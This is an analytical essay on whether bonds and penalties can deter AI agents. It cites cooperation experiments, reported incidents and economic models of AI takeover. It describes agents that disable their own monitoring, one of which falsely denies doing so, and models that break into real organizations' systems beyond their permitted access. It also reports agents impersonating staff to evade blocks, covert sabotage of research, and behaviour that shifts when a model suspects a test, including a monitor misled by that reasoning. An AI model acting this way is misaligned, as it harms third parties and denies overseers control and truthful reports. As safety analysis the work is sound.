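Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 language models on 38 games. One was the ten-round prisoner's dilemma that Ada and Ben play, with the same payoffs. The prompt gave the rules, the moves so far and the number of rounds. The models played each other and simple programs such as tit-for-tat. Three of them show how much the results differ across the cooperation games:

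| Model (developer) | Cooperation in round 1 | Cooperation in round 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 99–100% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 87% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano (OpenAI) | Under 3% | Under 3% |

People usually cooperate 10 to 20 percent of the time in the last round, by Affonso's account.

Gemini 3 Pro fits the theory best. It cooperated more than 54 percent of the time through round nine and never in round ten. Its written reasoning often mentioned trust and reputation before the last round, then switched to the vocabulary of strategy and defection. Cooperation didn't unravel before round ten, but this isn't necessarily a failure of reasoning, because a player whose partners cooperate to the end does best by defecting only in the last round.

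The Claude result is harder to interpret. Claude's reasoning referred to fairness and mutual benefit even in the last round, which suggests that it puts some value on cooperating. But Affonso can't rule out that Claude doesn't apply backward induction to such games. The difference matters for bonds. A model that is averse to betraying a partner has an inhibition in Carlsmith's sense, and should go on cooperating if the reward for defection rises a little. A model that doesn't apply backward induction may start defecting as soon as something draws its attention to the last round. Varying the reward for defection would help tell the two explanations apart, preferably with more at stake than points.

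This behavior also changes between versions. Over several generations of OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3 to 1.5 percent, while in Google's Flash models it rose from 8.3 to 56.8 percent. A bond based on observing one version could be far too small for the next.

Models can respond to the end of a game only if they know when it will come. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), models played 15 rounds and saw the current round number, but were not told when the game would end. Cooperation stayed between 89 and 95 percent through round 15. The paper's first version compared this with the prediction of backward induction, which applies only when players know which round is last. A later version corrected the mistake.

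A random ending should support cooperation better than a fixed one. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) found this pattern in its largest instruction-trained model (32 billion parameters), while smaller models responded the same way to both endings. None of the models worked backwards from the last round, which is called backward induction, and even the largest seemed only to associate open-ended games with cooperation. The paper suggests that backward induction may appear only in models larger than these, such as those in Affonso's study.

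Some models kept cooperating even when the game was likely to end after the current round. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) set the chance of ending after each round at 10, 25 or 75 percent. With Ada and Ben's payoffs, cooperation needs at least a 50 percent chance of another round, so it should fail when the chance of ending is 75 percent. In that version, 146 of 148 explanations from Google's Gemini mentioned how long the game might last, compared with 3 of 10 from OpenAI's model. One of the OpenAI explanations cites the 75 percent chance and then proposes cooperating to build trust. Ten explanations are too few for a reliable percentage, but this one shows that a model can mention the end of a game without acting on it.

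### Do fines change what models do?

If Gemini 3 Pro plays to earn points, a bond held until after round ten should change its last move. No experiment in this literature seems to have tested this. The closest ones impose fines during the game.

In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025), language-model agents started with assigned strategies, some of which involved punishing defectors, and could later switch. When the researchers let the agents judge the size of the penalty, defectors took over the population by the second iteration. When the researchers set higher penalties, all the agents adopted a cooperative strategy. The size of the penalty mattered, as the deterrence condition predicts. But the agents also punished the right targets very reliably, so detection and collection were effectively close to 1.

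*When Transparency Backfires* (2026) describes a game with a weaker enforcer. Each of n agents decides how much to pay into a pot, which is multiplied by r and divided equally among them. A leader can fine the others. With five agents and r = 2, an agent that keeps 10 instead of contributing it gives up a return of 2 × 10/5 = 4, for a net gain of 6. A fine of more than 6 therefore deters it if the fine is certain. But a fine can't exceed the agent's balance, and the leader can't be fined, so a selfish leader can keep the 10 without risk.

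Better reasoning may not be enough to make models cooperate without fines. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that models trained to reason at length became free-riders in games of this kind.

### Breaking the contract that holds the bond

*Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) describes EVMBench, a test of AI agents on 120 known flaws in smart contracts, taken from 40 codebases. The agents have to find a flaw, repair it, or exploit it on a private copy of Ethereum, where a program checks whether the money has moved. The test covered eight models in 14 configurations. Its developers concluded that the main obstacle was finding the flaw, rather than repairing or exploiting it.

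Every contract in such a test has a flaw, so a score doesn't measure the chance that an agent can break the contract holding its own bond. Suppose 5 percent of bond contracts have a serious flaw, and an agent finds half of these flaws and can exploit 80 percent of those it finds. Its chance of breaking that contract is then 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.02, or 2 percent. With V = 10 and W = 1,000, as in the earlier threshold calculation, a bond of 100 deters any agent with less than a 10 percent chance, so this bond looks ample.

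But the agent can look for a flaw before it decides. If it finds nothing, it keeps cooperating and gets its bond back. If it finds a flaw, its chance of success is now 80 percent, and only a bond of 3,950 would deter it. Contract code is usually public, so the agent may also be able to practice on a private copy, as the agents in EVMBench do. If practice raises its chance to 99 percent, the bond would have to be 98,000. Reading public code isn't a breach, so the enforcer has no grounds to take the bond at that stage.

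Better discovery therefore weakens bonds more than one would infer from the 2 percent. It also helps defenders, because a developer can run the same search before anyone deposits money. An attacker who practices on a copy also can't learn how people will respond. In the Neutron case, validators stopped a connected blockchain and prevented the attacker from getting most of the money.

Agents may not need a flaw in the contract if they can reach the people and computers around it. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic examined four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside systems. The models were doing security exercises, and their instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Over runs of roughly 10 to 34 hours, with no human directing them, the models broke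 into several organizations' systems. One model, Claude Mythos 5, published harmful software that 15 systems installed, and then got into a security company's database.

This is better evidence of practical ability than a benchmark, because the targets were real. But the models ran without the safeguards that Anthropic includes in its released products, and an agent that can get into one company's database can't necessarily capture a court or two-thirds of Ethereum's validators. Small enforcers are more exposed, such as an evaluator who keeps the password to an escrow account on an ordinary computer.

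### Why did agents switch off monitoring?

OpenAI described two cases in October 2026 in which agents weakened the systems that monitored them. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), one agent turned off automatic alerts to the security team during a repair. It had earlier been told not to send messages while searching a chat history, and it treated this as a reason to silence the alerts. The other agent was moving a program to a new system when it removed the program's monitoring to match a reference version, then falsely told the user that it hadn't.

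Both agents had considered whether to keep the monitoring, and both took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken it. OpenAI said the behavior could be "benign" over-persistence, in which an agent continues its task past limits it should respect, but that it had no satisfying explanation yet. Reuters' *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) adds that the cases arose in internal coding tasks and that OpenAI didn't count them among its most severe.

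Neither agent seems to have switched off the monitoring to commit another breach. The false denial looks more like concealment, but one false statement isn't enough to show that the agent had a plan. An agent may also misreport its work because it has lost track of what it did. OpenAI has found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and that a model trained to remember them stayed aligned for longer.

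A bond posted by the agent does little to prevent this kind of behavior, because the agent isn't comparing a gain G with an expected loss qcB. A bond posted by the operator can still help, because it gives the operator a reason to put the monitoring where the agent can't change it.

Unplanned damage to enforcement can also help an agent that does calculate. With q = 0.9, c = 0.8 and B = 100, a breach costs 72 on average. If a repair agent silences the alerts and q falls to 0.2, a breach costs only 16, although the bond and the body that collects it are untouched. Another agent with 60 to gain would then do better by defecting. The agent that weakens enforcement and the agent that benefits need not share motives or even know about each other.

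Pressure to finish a task can produce much more determined attacks. IT之家's *谷歌Gemini 4 Argon安全测试失控* (2026) reports that the research company Trajectory Labs asked agents running on Gemini 4 Argon for the official answers to mathematics problems that didn't exist, and instructed them never to stop or give up. About 40 agents began probing the real website of Epoch AI, the research institute behind the problem collection. They sent 36,411 requests in three hours, and some of their messages impersonated Epoch AI's staff. When the researchers blocked one route, the agents found others and shared ways around the restrictions. An agent that has no wish to escape supervision may still attack an enforcer that keeps it from finishing its task.

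### Signs of a longer plan

Anthropic's assessment of its four incidents gives the most careful account of motives. It found that the models were recklessly willing to cause harm to complete the task, and that biased reasoning led them to explain away evidence that their targets were real. It found no attempts at concealment, no coordination between agents and no goals beyond the assigned exercise, and in some runs the models tried to stop.

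The models also differed in what would have restrained them. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized its target was a real company but assumed the exercise allowed the attack. When Anthropic reran parts of the incident with added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often. An unreleased research model stopped on its own once it realized its target was real, although it usually continued when Anthropic reran the episode. Clearer information about permission and consequences might restrain these models more than a larger penalty would.

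In a separate report on its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic distinguishes a model that fails to notice a harm from one that recognizes the harm and acts anyway. In some of the report's transcripts, models of the second kind covertly sabotaged AI research when they objected to the experiment. This is closer to calculated defection, since the models had their own aim and hid what they were doing. But objecting to one experiment is a narrower motive than wanting power, and a model can covertly sabotage research without waiting until it can't be punished.

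Waiting requires an agent to think beyond its current task. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026), a report from the safety organization Apollo Research, describes a model that occasionally does so. While reading ordinary test transcripts, Højmark and Newman noticed that GLM-5.3 sometimes considered, without being prompted, whether training would reinforce its actions and so shape later models. In some cases, it reasoned that a bad action now could make similar actions more likely in the future.

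An agent could use such reasoning to protect its goals from retraining by behaving well until training ended. The AI that Bostrom imagines, which sacrifices itself so that people will trust its successor, would also need to reason this way. In the GLM-5.3 examples, however, the model seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developers wanted. Højmark and Newman suspect that the habit developed from reasoning about how to score well during training, and they recommend studying models while they are still in training, when this reasoning matters most.

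The evidence for strategic defection is therefore weaker than the evidence for the abilities it would need. Agents have entered protected systems and weakened their own monitoring, and at least one model sometimes considers more than its current task. None of these cases shows an agent that held back to avoid punishment and then attacked once punishment became impossible. A patient agent would produce no such case until it acted, but the lack of cases is not evidence that patient agents exist.

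### What happens when a model recognizes a test?

Newer models do better on many of these measures. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra respects security boundaries and stays within its authority better than GPT-5.6 Sol. In one of Anthropic's replications of the incidents, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 showed the harmful behaviors about 30 percent of the time in such replications. How well these rates predict behavior in real use depends partly on whether the models could tell they were being tested.

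Tests understate the danger from a model that behaves well whenever it suspects it is being tested. Suppose a model recognizes 90 percent of tests and behaves well in those, but breaks the rules in 20 percent of the situations it takes to be real. It will misbehave in only 2 percent of tests, compared with 20 percent of situations outside them.

A model's recognition that it is in a simulation can also make the danger look too large. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after writing, correctly, that their environment was simulated. They might have refused to take the same actions against a real company. Anthropic is therefore cautious about generalizing from this result in either direction.

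But a model's statement that it is in a simulation may be wrong, or may be an excuse. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its environment was simulated while it was attacking real systems. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the same outputs without the earlier context, the copies were much more likely to take the outputs as signs of a real system. When Anthropic edited the transcript to make the simulation less plausible, Mythos 5 acknowledged more risk of real harm but still attacked. It stopped attacking only when the evidence that the system was real was unambiguous.

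This complicates the proposal to deter agents by mixing staged opportunities with real ones. The earlier calculation assumed that a test makes defection less attractive, because the agent gains nothing and the enforcer is still there. An agent that mainly wants to finish its task may see things differently. It can complete a simulated task as well as a real one, and a test removes its main reason for restraint, which is that someone could get hurt. If t is again the chance it assigns to a test, and harming someone real would cost it I, it attacks when

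$$sW-(1-s)(B+F)-(1-t)I > V.$$

Suppose finishing the task is worth 100, giving up is worth 10, an attack works 60 percent of the time, and I is 80. Without a bond or other penalty, an agent that is sure the target is real expects 60 − 80 = −20 from attacking, so it gives up. If it thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the target is a test, it expects 60 − 8 = 52, so it attacks. Stopping it would now take a bond of more than 105, when no bond was needed before. Frequent tests can therefore make a bond better at deterring a calculating agent while weakening a reckless agent's restraint.

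After talking to Epoch AI, the researchers running the Trajectory Labs experiment moved it to a local copy of the website. Some agents recognized the copy, looked for the real site and reconnected to it. An agent that needs something only the real system contains has a reason to leave the test once it realizes it is in one.

A model's mistaken belief that it is in a test can spread to the enforcer. Anthropic tried new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event. They would have missed the incident involving Mythos 5, because the monitor accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated and nobody was being harmed, but they would have caught the other incidents Anthropic studied in depth. Anthropic's monitors that block actions as they happen caught these behaviors reliably.

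Records of real incidents avoid some of the problems of staged tests, but they are hard to turn into a rate. Anthropic eventually scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no further incidents as serious as the four. Most of those runs probably gave the model no chance to attack a real system, so four in 481 million is a poor estimate of how often a model attacks when it can. The incidents were also hard to find. Anthropic's first search missed one from January 2026, which its researchers came across in August while collecting transcripts for an outside investigation.

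## What restrains a stronger agent once no penalty can be collected?

An agent that can defeat every enforcer may still leave people something, because taking everything could leave it worse off. The economist Henry Thompson makes this argument in *Some economics of artificial superintelligence*, with ideas that economists first applied to bandits and autocrats. Thompson imagines an AI that gives no weight to human welfare and wants zinc that people own, which it can buy or steal.

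In the starting case, people can still punish theft, for example by fining the AI, limiting its electricity or taking a bond it has posted. Punishment gets the zinc back, but people also lose something by carrying it out. Suppose they lose 50 if they let a theft pass and 30 if they punish it. They will punish it, and the AI, foreseeing this, buys the zinc. If they would lose 80 by punishing the theft, they will let it pass, so the AI steals. Punishment therefore deters theft only if people lose less by punishing it than by tolerating it. By the same reasoning, an AI could take 20 at a time without being punished, unless people punished small thefts to discourage later ones.

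### Leaving something to take next year

Thompson then makes the AI too strong to punish but gives it equally strong rivals. If it takes everything, people move some of their production to a rival's territory. Let S be what the AI gets by taking everything this year, s what it gets in each later year after doing so, and T what it gets every year if it takes little enough that people stay. The discount factor δ measures its patience: a gain next year is worth δ times the same gain today. Taking part is at least as good as taking everything when

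$$\frac{T}{1-\delta} \;\ge\; S+\frac{\delta s}{1-\delta}, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \delta \;\ge\; \frac{S-T}{S-s}.$$

With S = 100, T = 40 and s = 10, the AI holds back only if its discount factor is at least 60/90, or about 0.67. An AI with a discount factor of 0.9 values taking 40 a year at 400. It values taking everything, which yields 100 now and 10 a year afterwards, at 190, so it holds back. With a discount factor of 0.5, it values taking 40 a year at 80 and taking everything at 110, so it takes everything.

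People need a rival AI that would take less from them, perhaps because it has less use for zinc. If the AIs collude, people have nowhere to go. That lack of alternatives can still restrain the AI, because people who have lost everything have little reason to produce more. The economist Mancur Olson called a ruler's stake in what its subjects produce an "encompassing interest". A patient AI with such an interest taxes people instead of plundering them.

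Thompson expects a superintelligent AI to be patient because, with backups, it has no natural lifespan, and warns that training AI systems to care only about the short term could make a powerful one more destructive. But patience restrains the AI only if it also expects to stay in power. Suppose its discount factor would be 0.95 if its position were secure, but each year it has a 30 percent chance of losing everything to a rival. Its effective discount factor is then 0.95 × 0.7 = 0.665, just below the threshold, so it plunders.

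In Thompson's hardest case, the AI has only one chance to take anything, and it will steal any large stock of zinc that people have already produced. So people produce only enough for themselves and offer to make more if the AI pays first. Thompson adapts this idea from Peter Leeson's work on trade with bandits in precolonial west central Africa. Let E be the value of the zinc to the AI on delivery, and I the value of ignoring people and using its time elsewhere. The AI pays in advance if its discount factor for the wait is at least I/E. With E = 50 and I = 40, the threshold is 0.8. This strategy works only if the AI can't force people to work and pays with something it can't take back, such as the formula for a vaccine.

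### What people keep

An AI can hold back and still leave people badly off:

| Situation | The AI holds back if | What people are left with |
| --- | --- | --- |
| They can punish theft | Punishing costs them less than tolerating theft | Their gains from trade |
| They can move to a rival | It is patient enough | What remains after the AI takes a share every year |
| They can't punish or leave | It is patient enough | What remains after a tax that the AI sets |
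| The AI has one chance to steal | They produce little in advance | Their gains from trade if it pays first, otherwise subsistence |

In the last case, people receive the same payoff from trade as in the first if the AI is willing to pay in advance, although Thompson writes that human welfare gets worse from one case to the next. If the AI isn't willing, people have only what they produce for themselves.

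The tax can be heavy. Suppose people would produce 100 a year without a tax, and production falls by 1 for each percentage point of tax. The AI collects the most at 50 percent. People then produce 50, the AI takes 25, and they keep 25, a quarter of what they would have without the tax.

The AI might collect more if it promised to limit what it takes, since people invest more when they trust the limit. Thompson suggests a fixed tax schedule, due process before the AI takes property, or a cap on its share. But without an enforcer, people can trust the promise only while their future output is worth more to the AI than what it could seize by breaking the promise.

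Thompson accepts that the same reasoning applies to slavery. A patient owner would provide food, health care and education if these increased what it could extract. Self-interest could therefore stop an AI from killing people without giving it any reason to free them.

Thompson concludes that full plunder requires three failures together: people can't punish the AI, they can't leave, and the AI is impatient. The value of s adds another condition. It was 10 in the example because the AI gets little once people stop producing. An AI that could run the mines itself would get more from what it had seized:

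| What the AI gets each year after taking everything (s) | Discount factor needed for restraint |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.67 |
| 25 | 0.80 |
| 35 | 0.92 |
| 40 or more | No discount factor below 1 is enough |

Once s exceeds T, patience no longer protects people, and a patient AI gains more from plunder than an impatient one.

### Making trade worth more than an attack

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that legal rights for AI systems could give people and AI systems a reason to keep trading. Under current law, an AI is its owner's property. The owner can shut it down or change its goals, and the AI can't enforce a contract. They model this situation as a prisoner's dilemma between people and an AI. Each side gets 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing, so both attack.

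A contract not to attack wouldn't help, because a successful attack is a disabling defection that leaves no court in which to sue. But courts can enforce small exchanges, such as computing time for a vaccine. Salib and Goldstein would therefore give AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, much as companies can. Property also gives an AI something to lose, which fines and bonds require.

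In Salib and Goldstein's example, each exchange brings each side 3, so after 1,667 exchanges trade has brought more than the 5,000 from an attack. They leave out discounting and say that including it would generally just mean more exchanges. But with a discount factor δ per exchange, even an endless series is worth 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. Two sides that trade once a day would have to value next year's gains at more than about 80 percent of this year's, and two sides that trade once a year at more than 99.94 percent. The argument therefore depends on frequent or large exchanges, and Salib and Goldstein expect billions of agreements.

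Salib and Goldstein also assume that attacking wipes out the attacker's earlier gains from trade. An AI that kept those gains would weigh an attack only against future trade. If 1,000 exchanges remained, worth 3,000 in total, attacking would yield more no matter how long the two sides had traded peacefully. They acknowledge that their peaceful outcome requires a game without a fixed number of rounds.

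Even when trade is worth more than an attack, each side will attack if it is sure the other is about to. If continued trade is worth 6,000 to the AI, it should trade only if it thinks people are less than 50 percent likely to attack. If trade is worth 10,000, the limit rises to 83 percent. This is one reason Salib and Goldstein favor granting AI systems rights early, while people could still exploit them. Giving up that advantage would be better evidence of peaceful intentions than a promise.

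Several studies connect trade with peace. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In an experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. In these cases neither side could cheaply replace everything the other produced, so the studies don't test what happens when one side can.

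Salib and Goldstein limit their argument to AI systems of moderate power, which have some chance of escaping human control but would risk a great deal in an open conflict. Granting rights would not save humanity, they argue, if the first systems considered for rights could already overpower it and had nothing to gain from trade. They think an AI would have to be extremely powerful to reach that point. It would have to win with almost no losses, before people could destroy the resources it wanted, or have so much computing power and energy that it never needed to delegate anything.

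An AI might use its rights to become ungovernable, by earning money and spending it on weapons or on improving itself. Salib and Goldstein would therefore combine rights with duties, such as a ban on self-improvement without human oversight. They would base the penalty on how far a breach helped the AI become ungovernable, even if the breach had done no harm yet, but the penalty has to be collected before the AI succeeds.

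### Does human work keep its value?

Mohseni replies that trade restrains an AI only while it needs something from people. Under Salib and Goldstein's numbers, even a gradual decline in that need could make an attack worth more than continued trade. Suppose the gain from each exchange starts at 3 and shrinks by 0.1 percent every time. Even without discounting, an endless series of exchanges adds up to only 3,000, less than the 5,000 an attack brings. If the gain shrinks by 0.05 percent, the series is worth 6,000 at first, but after about 365 exchanges the remaining trade is worth less than an attack.

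The same objection applies to Thompson's rival AIs. Competition can give people a larger share of the gains from working with an AI, but it can't create those gains. In Mohseni's model, if an AI would lose 10 percent of its output without people, competition between rivals may raise the human share to at most 10 percent of resources. That limit falls to zero as AI systems become independent of people.

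Thompson, like Salib and Goldstein, expects human work to stay valuable because of comparative advantage, the ability to do a task while giving up less than someone else would. Suppose an AI can use an hour of computing either to produce research worth 1,000 or to control robots that maintain ten server racks. A person maintains one rack an hour. The AI is ten times as fast, but it gives up research worth 100 for each rack it maintains, so it gains by hiring a person to maintain a rack for less than 100.

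This shows that the AI would rather trade with people than ignore them, but not that it would rather trade than take their land and energy. If the resources that keep a person alive for that hour could instead power computing that produced research worth 150, the AI would do better by taking the resources, even if the person worked for nothing. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (Eliezer Yudkowsky, 2024) makes this point with horses, whose work isn't always worth the hay they eat. Mohseni notes that the number of horses and mules in the United States fell by more than half once tractors and motor vehicles replaced them.

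Salib and Goldstein accept that this could happen if energy is what limits an AI, because people need energy to live. If chips are the limit, the AI can gain by hiring people and saving its chips for other work, because people don't compete with it for chips. They add that a very capable AI might end an energy shortage, for instance by helping to build fusion reactors. Mohseni answers that a comparative advantage isn't enough by itself, because what people add must be worth more to the AI than the resources they need to live as well as they did before AI.

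An AI that needs nothing from people might also have no reason to rob them. Thompson suggests that people could pay such an AI to limit pollution or other damage, though they would need to offer something it wanted. Mohseni agrees that people lose nothing if the AI can get all it wants without touching what they have. But an AI with open-ended goals could hurt them without violence by outbidding them for land, energy and materials.

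The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether human output will stay valuable enough to a much stronger agent. In a model by the economist Pascual Restrepo, AI can do any human task with enough computing, and wages eventually match the cost of the computing that would replace the worker. If the computing needed to replace an hour of plumbing costs 40, a plumber can earn no more than about 40 an hour, and that limit halves if the price of computing halves. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) adds that physical work may require so much computing that people keep doing it for a long time. They will keep doing it indefinitely only if computing stops growing or no amount of computing is enough to do the work.

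Employment may be a poor sign of bargaining power. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) describes a scenario in which people who are good at coordination join teams of AI workers and stay employed as AI improves, people whose strength is production lose their jobs, and wages fall for both groups.

Comparative advantage at a task doesn't guarantee people the work either. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) proves that letting AI carry out a whole chain of steps can be cheaper even when people have an advantage at one of them, however large. For example, if a person is better at the middle step of three, a company may still save money by letting AI do all three without interruption.

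*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that people will remain useful for checking AI's work and for handling situations where nobody can estimate the odds. But it also predicts that fewer and fewer experts will receive the value of checking, and it calls the human advantage in unfamiliar situations "strictly provisional".

An AI might also value people for reasons unrelated to cost. Salib and Goldstein speculate that training on human writing could make an AI prefer that people do certain tasks. Mossakowski and Grass (2026), in *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem*, suggest that human surprise and creativity could motivate an AI to cooperate. But these restraints would depend on the AI's values, and Thompson's argument was meant to avoid relying on those.

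Wages would be useful evidence, especially compared with the cost of the land, food and energy that workers need. Salib and Goldstein's case would be stronger if pay stayed well above that cost for years after AI became better than people at a job, and Mohseni's would be stronger if pay fell along with the price of computing. It would also help to know whether chips or energy limits the growth of AI. The most direct evidence would come from AI's own supply chain, because an AI could keep running after it stopped trading with people if robots could mine the materials, make the chips, and build and repair the power plants and data centers without human help.

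## Who can still impose forfeiture when the first enforcer has been captured?

An agent that needs nothing from people and can defeat everyone who resists it has no enforcer to fear. A less powerful agent may capture one enforcer and leave others in place. For example, a coalition with two-thirds of a blockchain's stake can keep the evidence against it off the chain, but it can't stop people from copying the ledger, deleting the coalition's coins from the copy and continuing there. Chung and Liu-Zhang call this penalty social slashing, because it relies on an authority outside the blockchain's own rules. They think it may be the only effective response to the attack they describe.

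### Steem and Hive

Users of Steem, a blockchain for social media, made such a copy in 2020. Steem's coin holders elect 20 witnesses, who serve as its validators. Steemit, the company behind the main website, had held a large stake since Steem's early days. A critic quoted in The Block's *Tron takeover?* said this stake was always meant to fund attracting users and building the community. In February 2020 Justin Sun, the founder of the Tron blockchain, bought the company and its stake. *SoK* puts the stake at 30 percent of all coins, although press reports at the time put it nearer 20 percent.

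The witnesses feared a takeover and froze the stake. On March 2, votes from the exchanges Binance, Huobi and Poloniex helped Sun's side replace all 20 witnesses, according to The Block's *Justin Sun stands by TRON's decision to overturn community governance rule* (2020). Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, said the exchanges had voted with their customers' deposits and called it a "de facto bribe attack", in which customers get convenience and the exchange gets their votes. Binance and Huobi denied taking bribes and withdrew their votes, but Sun won the struggle that followed. *Blockchain Takeovers in Web 3.0* (2024), which reconstructed Steem's stakes and elections, found that the chain's decentralization differed markedly before and after the takeover.

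On March 20, Sun's opponents started a copy of Steem called Hive. FXStreet's *Hive continues independence push as Steem stakeholders migrate to new chain* (2020) reports that holders received one Hive coin for each Steem coin. The distribution excluded Steemit's stake, then worth about $9.25 million, and accounts accused of lending their votes to Tron, and apparently some other holders by mistake. ForkLog reports that Hive also made holders wait 30 days before voting with new stake, to prevent another sudden takeover.

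Sun kept the company, its stake and control of Steem after the fork. He missed out only on the matching coins on Hive, so his loss depended on how much of Steem's value moved there.

For any recovery fork, let f be the probability that people agree on it in time, and v the share of the value that moves with them. The attacker loses a fraction fv of its stake on average, so fv takes the place of the collection probability c. In the earlier example with a gain of 60 and a bond of 100, c had to be above 2/3. If 80 percent of the value moves, f has to be above about 83 percent.

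Two months later, Sun's opponents lost coins. On May 20, a new change to Steem's rules took 23.6 million coins, worth about $6.3 million, from 64 holders. The coins were meant for an account opened less than two weeks earlier, CoinDesk reports. Sun denied involvement. An unknown person diverted the coins to Bittrex, an American exchange, hoping it would return them to their owners. "Exchanges are the last line of defense," said Hensley, one of Sun's opponents. But Bittrex announced that it would send the coins to a Steem wallet whose owner was unknown, according to CoinDesk's *Caught Up in Steem Squabble, Bittrex to Return Tokens Diverted*.

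Hensley and others sued. The *Memorandum Opinion* by Dillon, the federal judge in the case, addresses Bittrex's request to hand the disputed property to the court and let the rival claimants, including Steemit, argue over it. Steem users who followed the case in 2022 read the ruling as returning about 14 million coins to Steemit and leaving 8 or 9 million more in dispute. The dispute could reach the court because the coins had landed at an American company, and two years later the court was still working out who owned them.

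Both sides in this conflict took or froze the coins of people who had broken no rule of the blockchain. The witnesses froze Sun's stake because of what he might do, Hive punished some holders for how they had voted, and Steem's new witnesses took coins from their critics. People who dislike a fork can refuse to follow it, which gives holders some protection against a greedy majority but does little for an unpopular minority. Such seizures also weaken deterrence, as false accusations do when an employer holds the bond.

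### Ethereum's plan for a captured majority

*Ethereum proof-of-stake attack and defense* describes how people could respond if attackers finalized a dishonest history. The mildest response is to remove the attackers' validators but let them keep their coins. The attackers would have to queue to rejoin, which would delay a second attack. The page estimates that adding enough validators to double the total stake takes about 200 days. A harsher response is to cancel the attackers' past rewards and burn some or all of their stake. Honest validators would then build on a version of the chain that branched off before the attack or excluded the attackers. They would have a financial reason to do so, because the attackers' chain would penalize them for having voted against it.

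A fork can even reverse a withdrawal. If the attackers withdrew their stake the day after the attack, people can restart the chain from an earlier block, when the stake was still locked. But if the attackers have already sold the coins for dollars, the fork takes the coins from the buyers and leaves the attackers with the dollars. According to the page, a reversal would also harm people who had acted on the dishonest history in good faith, and it would likely face opposition from anyone who had profited from that history and from users who believe that nobody should override the code.

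Attackers can also target the people who have to agree on the fork. The page lists ways to weaken them, such as spreading misinformation, intimidating developers, joining them to delay decisions, and bribing influential figures. Many of these methods need little money or technical skill. An AI agent that could write persuasively under thousands of names could try several methods at once.

Such an agent wouldn't have to convince anyone that its attack was legitimate. Suppose a chain is worth nothing to an exchange unless most others use it, in which case the honest chain is worth 110 and the attackers' chain 100. The exchange moves to the honest chain only if it thinks the chance that most others will do so is above 100/210, or about 48 percent. An agent that lowers the exchange's estimate from 60 to 45 percent keeps it on the attackers' chain, even though the exchange would still prefer the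 honest one.

Impersonation is another risk. The agents that probed Epoch AI's website posed as its staff, and a more capable agent might pose as Ethereum's developers and announce a false recovery block. People can agree in advance on who will announce a fork and how to check their signatures, and some people have called for rehearsals of the response. However, an attacker could use a list of trusted people to decide whom to bribe or deceive.

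Delay also reduces how much can be forfeited. Hive started 18 days after the takeover of Steem. An attacker that could exchange 10 percent of its remaining coins each day for something outside the chain would have 15 percent of its original holding left by then. Slow withdrawals help, since two-thirds of Ethereum's stake would need more than a year to leave, but they don't hold back whatever the attackers have stolen, which may be gone within hours.

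### Tokens that split over a verdict

On Augur, a betting platform launched in 2018, people dispute a reported result by staking voting tokens on a different one, and each further round requires a larger stake. If that stake reaches 2.5 percent of all tokens, Augur forks into separate versions, one for each possible result. Token holders have up to 60 days to move their tokens to the version they believe, and they can't move them back. Attackers with 60 percent of the tokens can move them all to a version with a false result, but those tokens have value only if people want to bet there.

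This can also make borrowed votes expensive. When an attacker borrows tokens for an ordinary vote, the lender bears any fall in their price. In Augur, a borrower who moves the tokens to the false version may have to buy other tokens to repay the loan, if the lender can refuse tokens from that version.

EIGEN, the token of EigenLayer, extends the idea to failures that people can recognize but software can't prove, such as an oracle reporting a plainly false price. A challenger creates a version of the token in which the accused stakers have lost their stake. The challenger also posts a bond, which it loses if people reject the new version. Users and exchanges then decide which version to treat as the real one.

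Both designs need outsiders who can tell which version is right. Anyone could see that the attacker had emptied BonkDAO's treasury. But people may have disagreed in good faith about whether Ukraine had agreed to a mineral deal, and a split over that question might have left two versions, each with supporters. An agent accused of a clear breach would benefit from making it look like an honest disagreement. A split also disrupts everyone who uses the token, so people are unlikely to accept one over a single agent's bond of a few hundred dollars.

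### Does a fall in price punish the attacker?

An attacker's coins can lose value without any enforcer, because people who no longer trust the chain sell their coins. *Trust at Scale* (Budish, 2024) shows how much security depends on this. On Bitcoin, computers called miners compete to add blocks, and anyone with most of the computing power can rewrite recent history. Attackers who can put that power to another use after a few hours pay only for those hours. In Budish's main example, protecting Bitcoin against an attack worth $1 billion would then cost $2.6 trillion a year. If the attack also makes the attackers' equipment worthless, protection becomes about 2,500 times cheaper.

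A fall in price can hurt miners more than people who hold coins. Suppose a mining business earns 100, spends 60 on electricity and has 40 left to pay for its machines. If the coin's price falls permanently by 20 percent, the business earns 80 and has only 20 left for the machines, so they lose half their value, while a coin holder loses 20 percent.

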